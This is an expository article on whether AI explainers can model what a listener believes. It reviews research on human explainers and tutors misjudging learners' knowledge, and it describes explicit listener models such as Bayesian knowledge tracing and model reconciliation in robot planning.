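# Whether AI Systems Can Model a Listener's Beliefs While Explaining

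## What is mentalizing, and what does it do in an explanation?

Mentalizing means attributing beliefs, knowledge, goals and other mental states to someone and using them to predict or influence what that person does. Psychologists also call it theory of mind, because people can't observe someone else's beliefs and have to infer them from what that person says and does. People mentalize when they bluff at cards, break bad news or explain something, since an explanation that suits one listener may confuse another.

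The classic test of mentalizing is the false-belief task, which asks what someone will think or do when their belief differs from the facts. In the best-known version, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and most children give it from about the age of four. Younger children tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. The marble has to move because, if it stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly from the facts without considering what Sally believes.

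Someone who is listening to an explanation is often in Sally's position, acting on a belief that the person explaining knows to be wrong.

### Explaining Quarto, turn by turn

Researchers in Paderborn and Bielefeld, Germany, have studied everyday explanations using a board game called Quarto. In *Adding Why to What?*, Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) recorded 20 people explaining the game to 20 others who did not know it. Two players share 16 pieces and a four-by-four board. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow, and no two are alike. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share at least one of these traits. Unusually, your opponent chooses the piece you place. The researchers kept the game out of the room, so people had to explain it using only words and gestures.

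In this research, the explainer gives the explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is the thing being explained, here the game Quarto. The conversation that follows is an illustration, but the explainee's three questions are real. They come from interviews that Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) conducted for *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*. They interviewed nine explainers before and after they explained the game, and again while the explainers watched the recording.

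The explainer has never met the explainee, but she knows he is a student and guesses that he has probably played board games and will expect turns, a goal and a winner. This guess is the start of her partner model, her representation of what he knows, how expert he is and how closely he is following. One explainer whom Schaffer and colleagues interviewed assumed the listener would know that all players in a board game have their own pieces and colours. It is reasonable to expect a listener to believe this, but it is false for Quarto. An explainer who distinguishes the listener's belief from the facts can anticipate the mistake and say early on that the players share the pieces.

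She begins by comparing the game to Connect Four. The comparison relies on common ground, which is what both people know and know that they both know. He asks, "Can you also build a diagonal row?" From this she learns that he understands the idea of a row and is checking how similar the two games are. She says yes, and the rule about rows becomes part of their common ground.

Grounding is checking and signalling that something said has been understood. *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication* (Kopp and Krämer, 2021) takes from the psychologist Herbert Clark a scale of five signs that a listener has understood. From weakest to strongest, they are continued attention, a fitting next contribution, an explicit acknowledgement such as a nod, a paraphrase or completion of what the speaker said, and a word-for-word repetition of it. The listener's question about diagonals is a fitting next contribution.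 None of these signs makes understanding certain, but Clark requires only that the two believe the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose.

Next she tells him that each player picks the piece the other must place. He asks, "Do I choose a piece for you? Or do I choose for myself?" She had thought the rule was clear, but his question shows her that it was not. Finding out during the dialogue what the explainee has and has not understood is called monitoring. Here he revealed his confusion without being asked, but an explainer can also check for it. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), which applies these concepts to AI systems, treats diagnostic and verification questions as the means of monitoring. The explainer lowers her estimate of what he has understood and takes him through a single round: I hand you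 a piece, you place it, then you hand me one. Adjusting the explanation and the amount of help to what monitoring has shown is called scaffolding.

Now he knows the rule and finds it absurd. "Why should I give you that piece so that you can win?" Repeating the rule wouldn't help, because he has understood it. She has to work out what he must be thinking for the question to make sense. He probably sees handing over a piece as a favour to the opponent, and does not yet see that the outcome of the game depends on this choice. So she explains the strategy instead, telling him that you avoid giving away a winning piece for as long as you can, and that the safe pieces run out as the board fills up. Terfloth and colleagues describe the same kind of shift. An explainee could not see the rationale for choosing the opponent's piece, and his difficulty led the explainer to move from stating the rules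 to explaining their purpose.

By this point the explanation is no longer the one she had planned, because both of them have steered it with their responses. Researchers call this co-construction. *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations* (Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues, 2023), which analyses 51 explanations of the game Quarto, gives an example. An explainer was saying that the winner has to call out, as in another familiar game, when the explainee anticipated the comparison and supplied the name, Uno.

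### How much the partner model steers

The illustration makes the explainer look more attentive than real explainers say they are. Terfloth and colleagues showed explainers the video and asked why they had said what they said. The explainers gave 28 reasons for opening with the pieces and the rules, and 26 of these concerned their own plan for the explanation, regardless of the explainee. They gave 17 reasons for the later moves towards strategy and purpose, and nine of these concerned what the explainee needed. This suggests that the partner model has little influence at the start and a good deal more once the explainee has begun to talk. However, the numbers are small, and the explainers may have been wrong about what guided them.

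Explainers' partner models change during an explanation. In *Changes in Partner Models*, Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing (2024) had explainers in 59 pairs rate the explainee before and after the explanation on a scale from one to seven. Average agreement that the explainee "is a real game expert" rose from 3.38 to 4.34, and average agreement that he or she could contribute well to an explanation rose from 5.46 to 6.14. Ratings of how much the explainee liked playing games hardly changed. Buhl and colleagues describe a shift from a global model, based on stereotypes about age, gender or profession, to a local one informed by how this particular person behaves. The changes in ratings don't show whether explainers came to judge their listeners more accurately.

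*Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to link a game's rules to the reasons behind them. Trained explainers described Quarto to 104 people who did not know the game. They focused on the pieces and rules, focused on the strategy and point of the game, or explicitly connected the two. Listeners who heard the connected version knew better how to play than the other two groups combined, but they did not know more facts about the game. The advantage in knowing how to play was small, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in scores.

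In this experiment, the assigned condition determined which kind of explanation each person got, so the benefit did not depend on choosing an approach to suit the listener. A leaflet that always gave the reasons along with the rules might have provided some of the same benefit. A helpful explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person or machine that produced it was mentalizing.

### Two claims about explanation

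Much of this work draws on a framework that the psycholinguist Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues set out in 2020 and 2021. They hold that explaining is a social practice, an established but flexible pattern of joint action with roles and expectations, in which both parties build the understanding. The two parties also work out the explanandum, the thing to be explained, as they talk. In the Quarto example, it began as a set of rules and ended as strategy. Rohlfing and colleagues were criticizing explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems intelligible to people. In their view, the field treated an explanation as accurate information to hand over, fitted at best to a user profile drawn up in advance.

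Rohlfing and colleagues also give a simple formal sketch. Let C(t) stand for the explainee's understanding at time t. The explainer has no access to C(t), so she uses the signals he gives to form an estimate, M(C(t)). Her goal, G(t), is what she wants him to understand. Monitoring updates the estimate, and scaffolding addresses the difference between G(t) and M(C(t)). The goal also has a time index because it can change. After the question about giving away a winning piece, G(t) came to include strategy.

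The difference that guides the explainer is between her goal and her *estimate* of the listener's understanding. If the estimate is wrong, she may explain things he already understands and skip things he doesn't. The sketch does not specify how to estimate understanding from a frown or how to measure the difference, and Rohlfing and colleagues list both as questions for research. It is a proposal about what to look for, and it does not show that every good explainer, human or artificial, must work this way.

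Kopp, a computer scientist and one of Rohlfing's co-authors, and Krämer, a social psychologist, argue that conversational agents, meaning programs that hold a dialogue with a person, need both joint co-construction and mentalizing. Systems trained on surface-level data, they say, have neither. Such systems extract regularities from records of what people said, and those records don't contain the beliefs and intentions behind the words. Kopp and Krämer compare this approach to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without appeal to the mind.

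They ask a speaker to keep at least three things apart: her understanding of what the other person said (a "me-belief"), what she thinks he understood from what she said (a "you-belief"), and how far the two of them take that understanding to be shared (a "we-belief"). When the explainee asked whom he was choosing for, he showed the explainer that her you-belief was wrong. They think quick, coarse mentalizing should usually be enough, with deeper reasoning reserved for misunderstandings.

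Their paper appeared in March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT. The largest language model they could discuss was GPT-3, and they wrote that no system could hold "a half-decent coherent conversation" with a person. Today's chatbots can, but their fluency doesn't settle whether the paper's claim about the underlying process is outdated. That claim rested mainly on how people communicate, and a machine might do in some other way what people do by mentalizing. Training on text might instead produce something like mentalizing, because what people write depends on what they believe, and a system that tracked their beliefs would predict their words better.

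### What a chatbot has to go on

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is usually a language model with further training in answering questions and following instructions. It generates its reply one small piece at a time, each based on the conversation up to that point. A typed chat doesn't include the user's face or voice, so the conversation is nearly all the evidence available about the user, apart from any notes kept from earlier sessions.

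This takes away part of what the Quarto explainers relied on. Of Clark's five signs, continued attention is lost entirely, since a user who is thinking hard and one who has left both send nothing. Nods are lost too, though the user can type "ok" instead. But the more informative signs are mostly verbal, and all three of the explainee's questions would have worked just as well in writing. A chatbot has less evidence than a person across a table, but it may still have enough.

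### Behaviour, representation and cause

Suppose a user learning Quarto asks a chatbot the question about giving away a winning piece, and the chatbot switches from explaining the rules to explaining strategy, as the human explainer did. This raises three separate questions.

To count as adaptive, a system's explanations must vary with what the listener has and has not understood. One apt reply cannot show this, but an observer can test for it by varying the listener, without examining the system's internals. Even if the explanations do vary, they may come from pattern matching, which is producing a fitting response from surface cues that went with such responses in training, without representing what the listener believes. For example, in ordinary text a question about why a rule exists tends to be followed by a reason, so a system could learn to answer that question with a reason without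 representing anything about the particular user.

If an AI system represents the listener's beliefs, something inside it should differ between a user who thinks that Quarto players pick their own pieces and a user who knows that they do not, although the rules are the same in both cases. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what an explainer believes about the listener, even when the explainer is a person. Schaffer and colleagues found that explainers often stopped while believing that the explainee still had gaps in understanding, some of which they thought unimportant or impossible to close without playing the game. An onlooker might have thought that the explainers had not noticed these gaps.

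A system could contain information about the user that has no effect on its reply, much as a lecturer can notice blank faces and carry on reading from her notes. Kopp and Krämer's account counts only mental states that play a causal role in choosing what to do in the interaction. To test for that role, researchers can change what the system represents about the listener, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the explanation changes. Even if a system passed this test, philosophers might still disagree about whether it mentalizes or only imitates someone who does.

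## How well do people track what a listener knows?

People are the natural standard for an AI that explains, but they often misjudge what their listeners know, and it would be odd to fail an AI on a test that most people fail too. *How We Know – and Sometimes Misjudge – What Others Know*, by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1999), reviews the research on how people judge each other's knowledge and proposes an account of how they do it.

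### Starting from what you know yourself

Suppose a keen cyclist is telling her neighbour how to mend a puncture. On Nickerson's account, she begins with a model of her own knowledge. She knows what a tyre lever is, that the air is in a tube inside the tyre, and that the thorn that made the hole may still be stuck in the tyre. She then corrects for what she believes is unusual about her knowledge. Most people have never used a tyre lever, so she takes that out, which leaves a default model of what anybody might know. Next she adds what she knows about this neighbour. He is a plumber, so he will know how to find a leak by holding something under water. This gives her an initial model of him. As they talk, she revises it based on what he says and does, and it becomes a working model. If he asks why she is running her thumb round the inside of the tyre, she learns that he hasn't thought of the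 thorn.

The working model is what researchers on explanation call a partner model, and the evidence for revising it comes from monitoring.

Nickerson thought it reasonable to start from your own knowledge when estimating what someone else knows. It is readily available, and it is usually a fair guess because people share a language and many everyday facts. Correcting that guess is harder, because you have to notice both that you know something and that other people may not. A cyclist telling her neighbour how to mend a puncture, for example, may have learned the words "tyre lever" as an adult and can remember not knowing them. But she has known about the inner tube since she was six, so it doesn't occur to her to explain it, and her neighbour may look for the hole in the outer tyre.

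People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. It arises because they start from their own knowledge and adjust too little, a pattern psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. Suppose three in ten of the cyclist's neighbours know a certain fact, and she knows it too. If she starts from "everyone knows this" and makes only half the necessary correction, she will guess 65%. Someone who doesn't know the fact starts from "no one knows this" and, also correcting by half, guesses 15%. The error is egocentric because its direction depends on what the person judging knows.

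Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others' knowledge*, cite several studies in which teachers of various subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew. In their own four experiments, participants spent several rounds studying trivia questions and estimating what percentage of novices would know each answer. Tullis and Feder distinguish calibration, which is whether such estimates are right on average, from resolution, which is whether they separate the questions many novices could answer from those few could. An explainer with good resolution who overestimates listeners' knowledge will make the whole explanation too advanced, but will at least slow down at the hardest part.

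The curse of knowledge also appears in false-belief tasks, which adults are supposed to have mastered. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) used a more sensitive measure than the one for children and found that adults who knew how an event had turned out were worse at judging what someone else would believe about it. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Curse of knowledge*, later researchers with larger samples found an effect less than half the original size and doubted that it matters much in everyday life. This bias is probably real but small.

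*Predicting others' knowledge* presents a rival to the view that people start from their own knowledge. In its account, people weigh whatever cues are available, and their own knowledge is only one of them. The paper's three experiments support the idea that the weight people give each cue depends on the conditions and on how informative the cue is. Both accounts allow for a curse of knowledge, since people's own knowledge is often the most obvious cue they have. But if people always start from their own knowledge, better information about the listener can only help them correct further, whereas if they weigh cues, a good enough cue could displace their own knowledge altogether.

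### Sorting out who knows what

People in conversation can give each other such cues. In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark published an experiment in which pairs of people had to arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others did not, and they worked out almost immediately from the conversation which kind of partner they had. Experts adjusted their use of names and descriptions to suit the partner, and novices learned some of the names as they talked.

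Suppose a speaker names a skyscraper and her partner asks whether it is the one with the sloping roof. From the question, the speaker learns something about her partner that also applies to the next picture, which nobody has mentioned yet. If she describes that one without waiting to be asked, she is using at least a rough model of her partner. This behavior is the best evidence in this section that people quickly revise their view of a listener and use it.

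The task made it easy to track what a partner knew, though, because there were only two kinds of partner to tell apart, and a failed reference was obvious at once when the partner couldn't find the picture. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, argue that people build up common ground by judging together whether they have understood each other, which is how one pair went from 54 words for a figure to four by the sixth round. In an explanation, both people may judge that the listener has understood when he has not.

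It is also unclear how detailed these models are. In 2007 Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar taught pairs of people 24 names for unfamiliar shapes. Some pairs learned 18 of the names together and others only six, and the speaker learned the rest alone. The speaker then had to get the partner to pick out particular shapes. Speakers who had learned most of the names with their partner were more likely to use a name the partner had never heard. Wu and Keysar concluded that people rely on a rough sense of how much they share instead of tracking each item. When Daphna Heller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, speakers who used a name only they had learned almost always added a description of the shape. That is hard to reconcile with Wu and Keysar's conclusion, because a speaker who thought the partner knew the name would have had no reason to describe the shape.

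### Knowing what someone knows, and forgetting to use it

Understanding what another person knows helps only if you use that understanding. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) tested whether adults do. Each participant sat at a grid of objects and followed a "director's" instructions about which ones to move. Before the game started, the participant hid an object in a bag, so only the participant knew what was in it. Suppose the bag holds a roll of sticky tape, a cassette tape is in plain view, and the director says to move the tape. She can only mean the cassette, because she doesn't know about the roll.

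Participants often still took the director to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. They did so even in a second experiment, where they believed she was wrong about what was in the bag, much like Sally, who is wrong about where her marble is. Keysar and colleagues conclude that adults can tell their own beliefs from other people's when they stop to think about it, but don't reliably do so when interpreting what someone says.

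Other researchers have questioned this conclusion. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares directors who read from a script with directors who choose their own words, and attributes the errors to the script. Listeners can reasonably expect a speaker to say enough to pick out the right object, and the critical instructions in the original experiments did not. On this view, the participants were reasoning about the speaker, but the script made the speaker unusually unhelpful. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task is a reliable test of theory of mind in communication. A participant could avoid every mistake by ignoring the bag, without thinking about the director's beliefs.

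These objections make it hard to say how often adults fail to consider what another person knows, but it is fairly clear that they sometimes do under time pressure and with a distracting object in front of them. Keysar and colleagues also tested people who were following instructions, whereas an explainer has the harder job of choosing what to say next while thinking about the subject.

### What tutors miss

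People should track a listener's knowledge best in one-to-one tutoring, since a tutor can ask the pupil anything at any time. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) had 11 undergraduates in biology or nursing each teach two 13- or 14-year-olds about the circulation of the blood. Twice in each session, the pupil drew and explained the path that blood takes around the body, while the tutor drew and described the path they thought the pupil believed it took. The researchers could then compare the pupil's understanding with the tutor's estimate of it.

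The study covered both individual facts and the overall picture. Its checklist had 38 correct pieces of knowledge, of which the pupils missed 46%. Tutors were moderately good at noticing when a pupil lacked a piece of knowledge (63% of the time) but rarely noticed when a pupil believed something false (7% of the time).

For the overall picture, the researchers sorted the drawings into seven types, such as a single loop in which blood goes out from the heart and comes back. The scientifically correct type has two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. Tutors identified the pupil's type 82% of the time when the pupil had the correct one, and 15% of the time when the pupil had any other. The 82% is weak evidence that tutors could tell who had understood, because they attributed the correct picture to pupils in 77% of cases overall. A tutor who always assumed that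 the pupil had understood would score 100% on pupils with the correct picture and 0% on the others.

When the tutors taught in whatever way they liked, every one of them thought the pupil had the correct picture, and they caught none of the mistaken beliefs. When the researchers allowed them only neutral prompts that got the pupil to explain and gave no information about the subject, they caught 13%. Jeong and colleagues infer that novice tutors don't build a detailed model of the pupil and simply assume that pupils know what they have been told. Equipment failure left the researchers with only 15 usable pairs, five of which involved free tutoring, and every tutor used the prompts second, after some practice. It still makes sense that tutors would find out more about what a pupil believes when they have to listen.

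Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment of Tutees' Understanding?*, repeated the exercise in Germany, using a method that Chi, Siler and Jeong had developed further in 2004. Each of the 22 pairs consisted of a biology student as tutor and a pupil aged about 12 or 13. At the end, the pupils took a test of 25 multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer reflected a particular misconception, and the tutors predicted their pupil's answer to each one.

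| After tutoring | What the pupils showed | What the tutors believed |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts understood correctly | 49% | 58% |
| Concepts understood incorrectly | 43% | 26% |
| Pupils with a correct picture of the circulation | 36% | 82% |

Tutors predicted the pupil's exact answer on 43% of the questions. Pupils answered 49% of the questions correctly, so a tutor who always predicted the correct answer, regardless of the pupil, would have done slightly better. The rows for concepts do not add up to 100% because pupils could also tick "don't know".

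One result seems to go against the curse of knowledge, which should have made the tutors who knew most the least accurate. Tutors who scored higher on a test of their own biology knowledge were more accurate about their pupils' understanding, with correlations of 0.47 for individual concepts and 0.48 for overall understanding. Herppich and colleagues suggest that people who understand a subject deeply can also make finer distinctions between ways of misunderstanding it. That seems plausible, and it fits with Nickerson's account if their knowledge includes which mistakes beginners make. But the better-informed tutors may also have taught better. Their pupils would then have understood more, and the tutors' habit of assuming that a pupil has understood would have been right more often.

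The same problem affects another of their findings. Tutors' accuracy correlated at 0.59 with how well the pupils understood the circulation, and Herppich and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate assessment is important for teaching. They may be right, but if tutors credit nearly everyone with understanding, they will automatically be more accurate about pupils who do understand.

Jörg Wittwer, Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl gave three reasons in 2010 why tutors are so bad at tracking what a learner knows, which Buhl and colleagues summarize. Explainers assume that others know what they know, they don't look for information about what the learner has understood, and explaining leaves them little attention for the learner. Herppich and colleagues discuss earlier research on tutoring that points to a further reason. Tutors mostly follow a script, a mental list of topics to cover,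 and move on when they have covered them.

All this suggests that tutors fail mainly at finding out what a learner knows, and that they can use good information once they have it. In a 2005 study by Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, experts advising laypeople received information about what each person already knew. The experts adapted their explanations to it, and the laypeople misunderstood less and learned more.

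### Do listeners' responses change the model?

In Nickerson's final step, speakers revise their estimate of what the listener knows in light of what the listener does. The Quarto study by Buhl and colleagues is one of the few to look for this revision during an explanation. Explainers rated their listeners as more knowledgeable about games after the explanation than before it. To find out whether this change was related to what the listeners had said, the researchers counted different types of listener contributions in all 59 explanations, such as factual questions, summaries and paraphrases. They expected explainers to give higher ratings to listeners who asked factual questions or put the explainer's points into their own words.

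The study found no link between the rating of knowledge and any type of contribution. But explainers rated listeners as better at contributing to an explanation when the listeners had asked more factual questions (a correlation of 0.31), summarized more (0.32) or paraphrased more (0.27). They rated listeners as more interested when the listeners had paraphrased or had asked questions that expressed surprise or disbelief.

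Even the evidence for these links is weak. Buhl and colleagues tested 91 correlations between 13 types of contribution and seven ratings. Six were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. The researchers had predicted some of the six, which makes those more credible, but they acknowledge that the correlations are small.

The study might have missed a real effect on judgements of knowledge, for two reasons. Explainers had to say whether the listener was "a real game expert", which is more about the person than about what he had learned of Quarto in the last five minutes. The questions were also counted without regard to their content. A listener who asks about diagonal rows is following, while one who asks whom he is choosing a piece for is not, so the effects of such questions on the explainer's estimate could cancel out. But the result is also what you would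 expect if explainers, like the tutors, raised their estimate of the listener mostly because they had just explained the game to him.

### Could people manage without mentalizing?

If people are this poor at tracking what a listener knows, perhaps conversation doesn't depend on it. Several researchers think conversation relies largely on something that takes less mental effort. Many linguists and philosophers, following the philosopher Paul Grice, have instead held that people communicate by forming beliefs about each other's beliefs. On this view, the speaker intends the listener to recognize what she means, and the listener works out what she intends. *Mindreading and verbal communication* (2002) describes this tradition.

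In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people in dialogue come to understand each other largely through priming, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it. Two people talking therefore drift towards the same words and constructions and, because words and ideas are linked, towards the same way of thinking about the situation. This process, which they call alignment, doesn't require either person to model the other. If something doesn't fit, one of them asks or rephrases, and they reason about each other's minds only when that fails.

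In 2014, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes introduced the term submentalizing for general processes, such as attention and memory, that can make people behave as though they were mentalizing. In one experiment, people count dots on the walls of a pictured room with a cartoon figure in it. They are slower when the figure faces only some of the dots, perhaps because they automatically register what it sees. But they also slow down when an arrow replaces the figure, so the effect may arise because both draw attention to one side of the room.

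*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, takes a position in between. It describes how someone could, within limits, keep track of what others perceive, know and believe without representing those beliefs as beliefs. For instance, an observer might register where Sally last saw the marble and expect her to go there, with no notion that Sally takes something to be true. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that infants, chimpanzees and adults with a lot on their minds may work this way. This could apply to adults explaining something difficult, since they have a lot on their minds too.

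In *Mind Reading at Work*, the computer scientist Peter Wallis (2021) applies this kind of thinking to machines. He is replying directly to Kopp and Krämer, who argue that conversational agents need co-construction and mentalizing. Wallis agrees with them about the problem but thinks that two parties can cooperate without common ground. His example is a program that takes pizza orders. When a caller says only "Peperoni, peppers, no olives", the program looks for the best match in its library of things it can do. The best match is "order a pizza", which has slots for toppings to include and leave out, so the program replies that the caller wants to order a pizza. It has no model of what the caller believes and never builds up a shared picture of the pizza with him, and Wallis openly calls this a way to "fake mind reading".

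He expects the program to make mistakes but thinks they matter less than one might suppose, because people correct misunderstandings as they talk. Most remarks fit what came before. When one doesn't, people notice and try to make sense of it. If a customer asks a shopkeeper "Do you sell stamps?" and hears "First or second class?", he notices that this doesn't answer his question and easily works out that the shop sells them. People object or ask for a repeat only when they can't make sense of a remark. A program that misjudges a caller can therefore rely on the caller to say so.

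### What each view can explain

Priming accounts well for some of what happens when people explain Quarto. For example, once the explainer has talked about a "row", the listener talks about rows too. Priming accounts less well for why people explain things at all. An explanation starts from a difference in knowledge, and people can share words without sharing the knowledge. A listener who wrongly thinks that each Quarto player has a separate set of pieces can still talk about "pieces", "turns" and "rows" with somebody who knows that the players share the pieces.

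Wallis's program deals with that case if the misunderstanding comes out. The listener reaches for "his" pieces, or asks whose they are, and the explainer corrects him. But people often don't know they have misunderstood. The German pupils could tick "don't know" whenever they were unsure, yet after an hour or more of individual attention they still answered 43% of the questions wrongly, and they had no reason to ask for a correction. Someone ordering a pizza discovers a mistake when it arrives, but a pupil with a wrong idea of how blood circulates may not discover it until the exam. Wallis's argument is a good one for the tasks he wrote about, which have a known set of goals. A program that explained things in the same way would need a library entry for every misunderstanding worth catching, and a way to detect those the listener never mentions.

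An explainer with a model of the listener can, at least in principle, do several things that less demanding processes can't do easily. She can anticipate a mistake, as when she says early on that the players share the pieces, and she can ask a question that would reveal it. She can leave out what the listener already knows. She can also answer the same question differently for two people who are confused about different things.

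The traditional view doesn't easily account for how much explaining people do without modelling what the listener knows. The tutors who taught as they liked showed no sign of distinguishing pupils who had understood from those who had not. Many of them presumably still taught their pupils something, because a sensible list of topics, clearly explained, is useful to most beginners. If everyone who explains constantly consulted a detailed model of the listener, these tutors should have noticed more than they did.

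The two views conflict less than they seem to. Pickering and Garrod allow for reasoning about the other person when simpler repairs fail, and Kopp and Krämer expect most mentalizing to be quick and coarse. Although nobody has measured the proportions, the evidence on the whole suggests that explainers rely mostly on habit, scripts and the listener's own questions, and occasionally think about what the listener believes, usually because something has gone wrong.

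### The human standard

People form a model of the listener and revise it, sometimes within a few sentences. They are quicker to judge whether someone is an expert or a novice than to work out exactly what that person has misunderstood. They rely on what they themselves know, and they assume that the listener has understood what they have said.

An AI that matched the novice tutors would therefore not have achieved much. Its ability would also be easy to overrate, because a system that always assumes understanding will score well if most listeners in the test have understood. Jeong and colleagues' tutors, for example, scored 82% on the pupils who had understood correctly. A fair comparison has to report separately how often the system notices a gap when a listener has one and how often it notices a mistaken belief. The tutors scored 7% on mistaken beliefs, but they were beginners teaching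 children they had only just met, and an experienced teacher who knew the class might do much better.

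## How can a machine be built to keep an explicit model of its listener?

The novice tutors mostly assumed that pupils had understood whatever they had just heard. A programmer can help a machine avoid this assumption by giving it a stored estimate of what the listener knows and a rule for updating that estimate when the listener responds. Such a model is explicit because its designers decide in advance what it records about the listener, and anyone with access to the program can read it. Researchers built such models long before chatbots, mostly for tutoring software, robots and on-screen agents.

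### Estimating which skills a learner has

Knowledge tracing estimates how likely a learner is to have mastered each skill, based on the learner's successive answers. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed the best-known version in the 1990s for a program that taught students to write short pieces of code. Some tutors built on language models now include it. Corbett and Anderson divided the subject into small rules. In algebra, for example, one such rule would be to solve *ax* = *b* for *x* by dividing both sides by *a*.

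At any moment, the learner either knows a rule or doesn't. The program has only the answers to go on, and these are an imperfect guide, because a learner who knows the rule can slip and one who doesn't can guess correctly. The calculation therefore uses four numbers for each rule:

- L, the probability that the learner already knows the rule
- S, the probability of a slip by someone who knows it
- G, the probability of a correct guess by someone who doesn't
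- T, the probability that someone who doesn't know the rule learns it from one attempt

After each answer, the program revises L using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence:

After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

It then allows for the chance that the learner has just learned the rule:

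New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose L is 0.4, S is 0.1, G is 0.2 and T is 0.15. Out of 100 learners like this one, 40 know the rule and 60 don't. Of the 40, 36 answer correctly and four slip. Of the 60, 12 guess correctly and 48 get it wrong. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from learners who know the rule, so a correct answer raises the estimate to 36/48, or 0.75. Allowing for learning adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings it to about 0.79. There are 52 wrong answers, only four of them from learners who know the rule, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 4/52, or about 0.08. Allowing for learning brings it back up to about 0.22.

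The program keeps setting problems until the estimate for every rule in a section reaches 0.95. With these numbers, a learner reaches that level on a rule after two correct answers in a row, while one who starts with a mistake then needs three correct answers in a row.

The learning step raises the estimate by the same fraction of its distance from 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. After the wrong answer, nearly two thirds of the estimate of 0.22 comes from the assumption that the learner may have learned something from the attempt. That is reasonable if the program rejects mistakes and offers hints, but it is a mild form of the tutors' assumption that teaching has worked. The model also leaves out forgetting, so it assumes that a learner who has mastered a rule will always know it.

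The results depend on sensible values for the four numbers. If G were 0.6 and S were 0.5, people who didn't know the rule would answer correctly more often than people who did, and a correct answer would lower the estimate. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* derives limits on the numbers by requiring the model to behave reasonably. In practice, researchers choose values that fit the records of earlier students.

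Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, report how well the estimates predicted test scores for 25 programming students. On three tests, the model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, and the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. It was less accurate at predicting which students would do better. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, which most students found easy, and 0.66 on the third.

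The researchers also compared these students with 21 others who did only the 38 required problems. Of the students who continued until the program counted every rule as mastered, 56% scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of the others. But they also did 29 more problems on average, so a program that gave everyone 29 extra problems, regardless of their mistakes, might have produced some of the same gain.

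The model's predictions were consistently a little too high, probably because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the program. The program displayed a chart of skills with a tick beside each one the student had mastered, so a student could get problems right by using whichever operation had no tick yet. A student who did this would give the same answers as one who understood, and would get the same estimate. Any system that infers understanding from answers could make the same mistake. In line with this explanation, Corbett and colleagues found that the model overestimated most for students who knew the fewest facts about the subject (a correlation of −0.63).

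Knowledge tracing estimates whether a learner has a skill, but doesn't record what the learner believes instead. If a student thinks that you solve *ax* = *b* by subtracting *a*, the model lowers its estimate that the student knows the correct rule, but it has no record of the subtraction rule. Corbett and colleagues say that their tutoring programs generally don't try to diagnose misconceptions, which are what the human tutors were worst at noticing.

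### Correcting a false picture

To represent a listener's false belief, a machine needs a description of the world as the listener believes it to be. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use such a description in AI planning, which is about finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, they consider a robot that stores its own model of its task and an estimate of its user's model. When a plan that is best according to the robot's model looks wrong according to the user's, the robot explains the plan by correcting the user's model. They call this model reconciliation.

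Their example is Fetch, a robot with wheels and one arm. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The user doesn't see why it has to tuck in its arm, and thinks that three steps would be enough. The two models differ on three points:

| | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| The arm has to be tucked in before the robot moves | Yes | No |
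| The body has to be lowered before the robot moves | Yes | No |
| Tucking in the arm also lowers the body | Yes | No |

The robot could explain all three differences, but it only needs to say that it has to tuck in its arm before moving. Once the user accepts this, she can no longer think of a shorter plan, and the robot's four steps look right to her. The other two differences remain, but they don't affect her view of this plan.

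An explanation is a set of corrections to the estimate of the user's model. It is complete if no other plan is better than the robot's in the corrected model. The program looks for the smallest complete explanation. It starts from the estimate, changes one fact at a time to match its own model, and works out the best plan after each change, until the robot's plan is as good as any other. With three differences between the models, there are only eight combinations of changes to consider, but with 20 there are more than a million, so the researchers also developed ways of searching the more promising ones first.

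Rohlfing and colleagues left open how to measure the difference between the explainer's goal and her estimate of the listener's understanding. Here the goal is for the user to see why the plan is a good one, and the number of corrections needed to reach that goal measures the difference.

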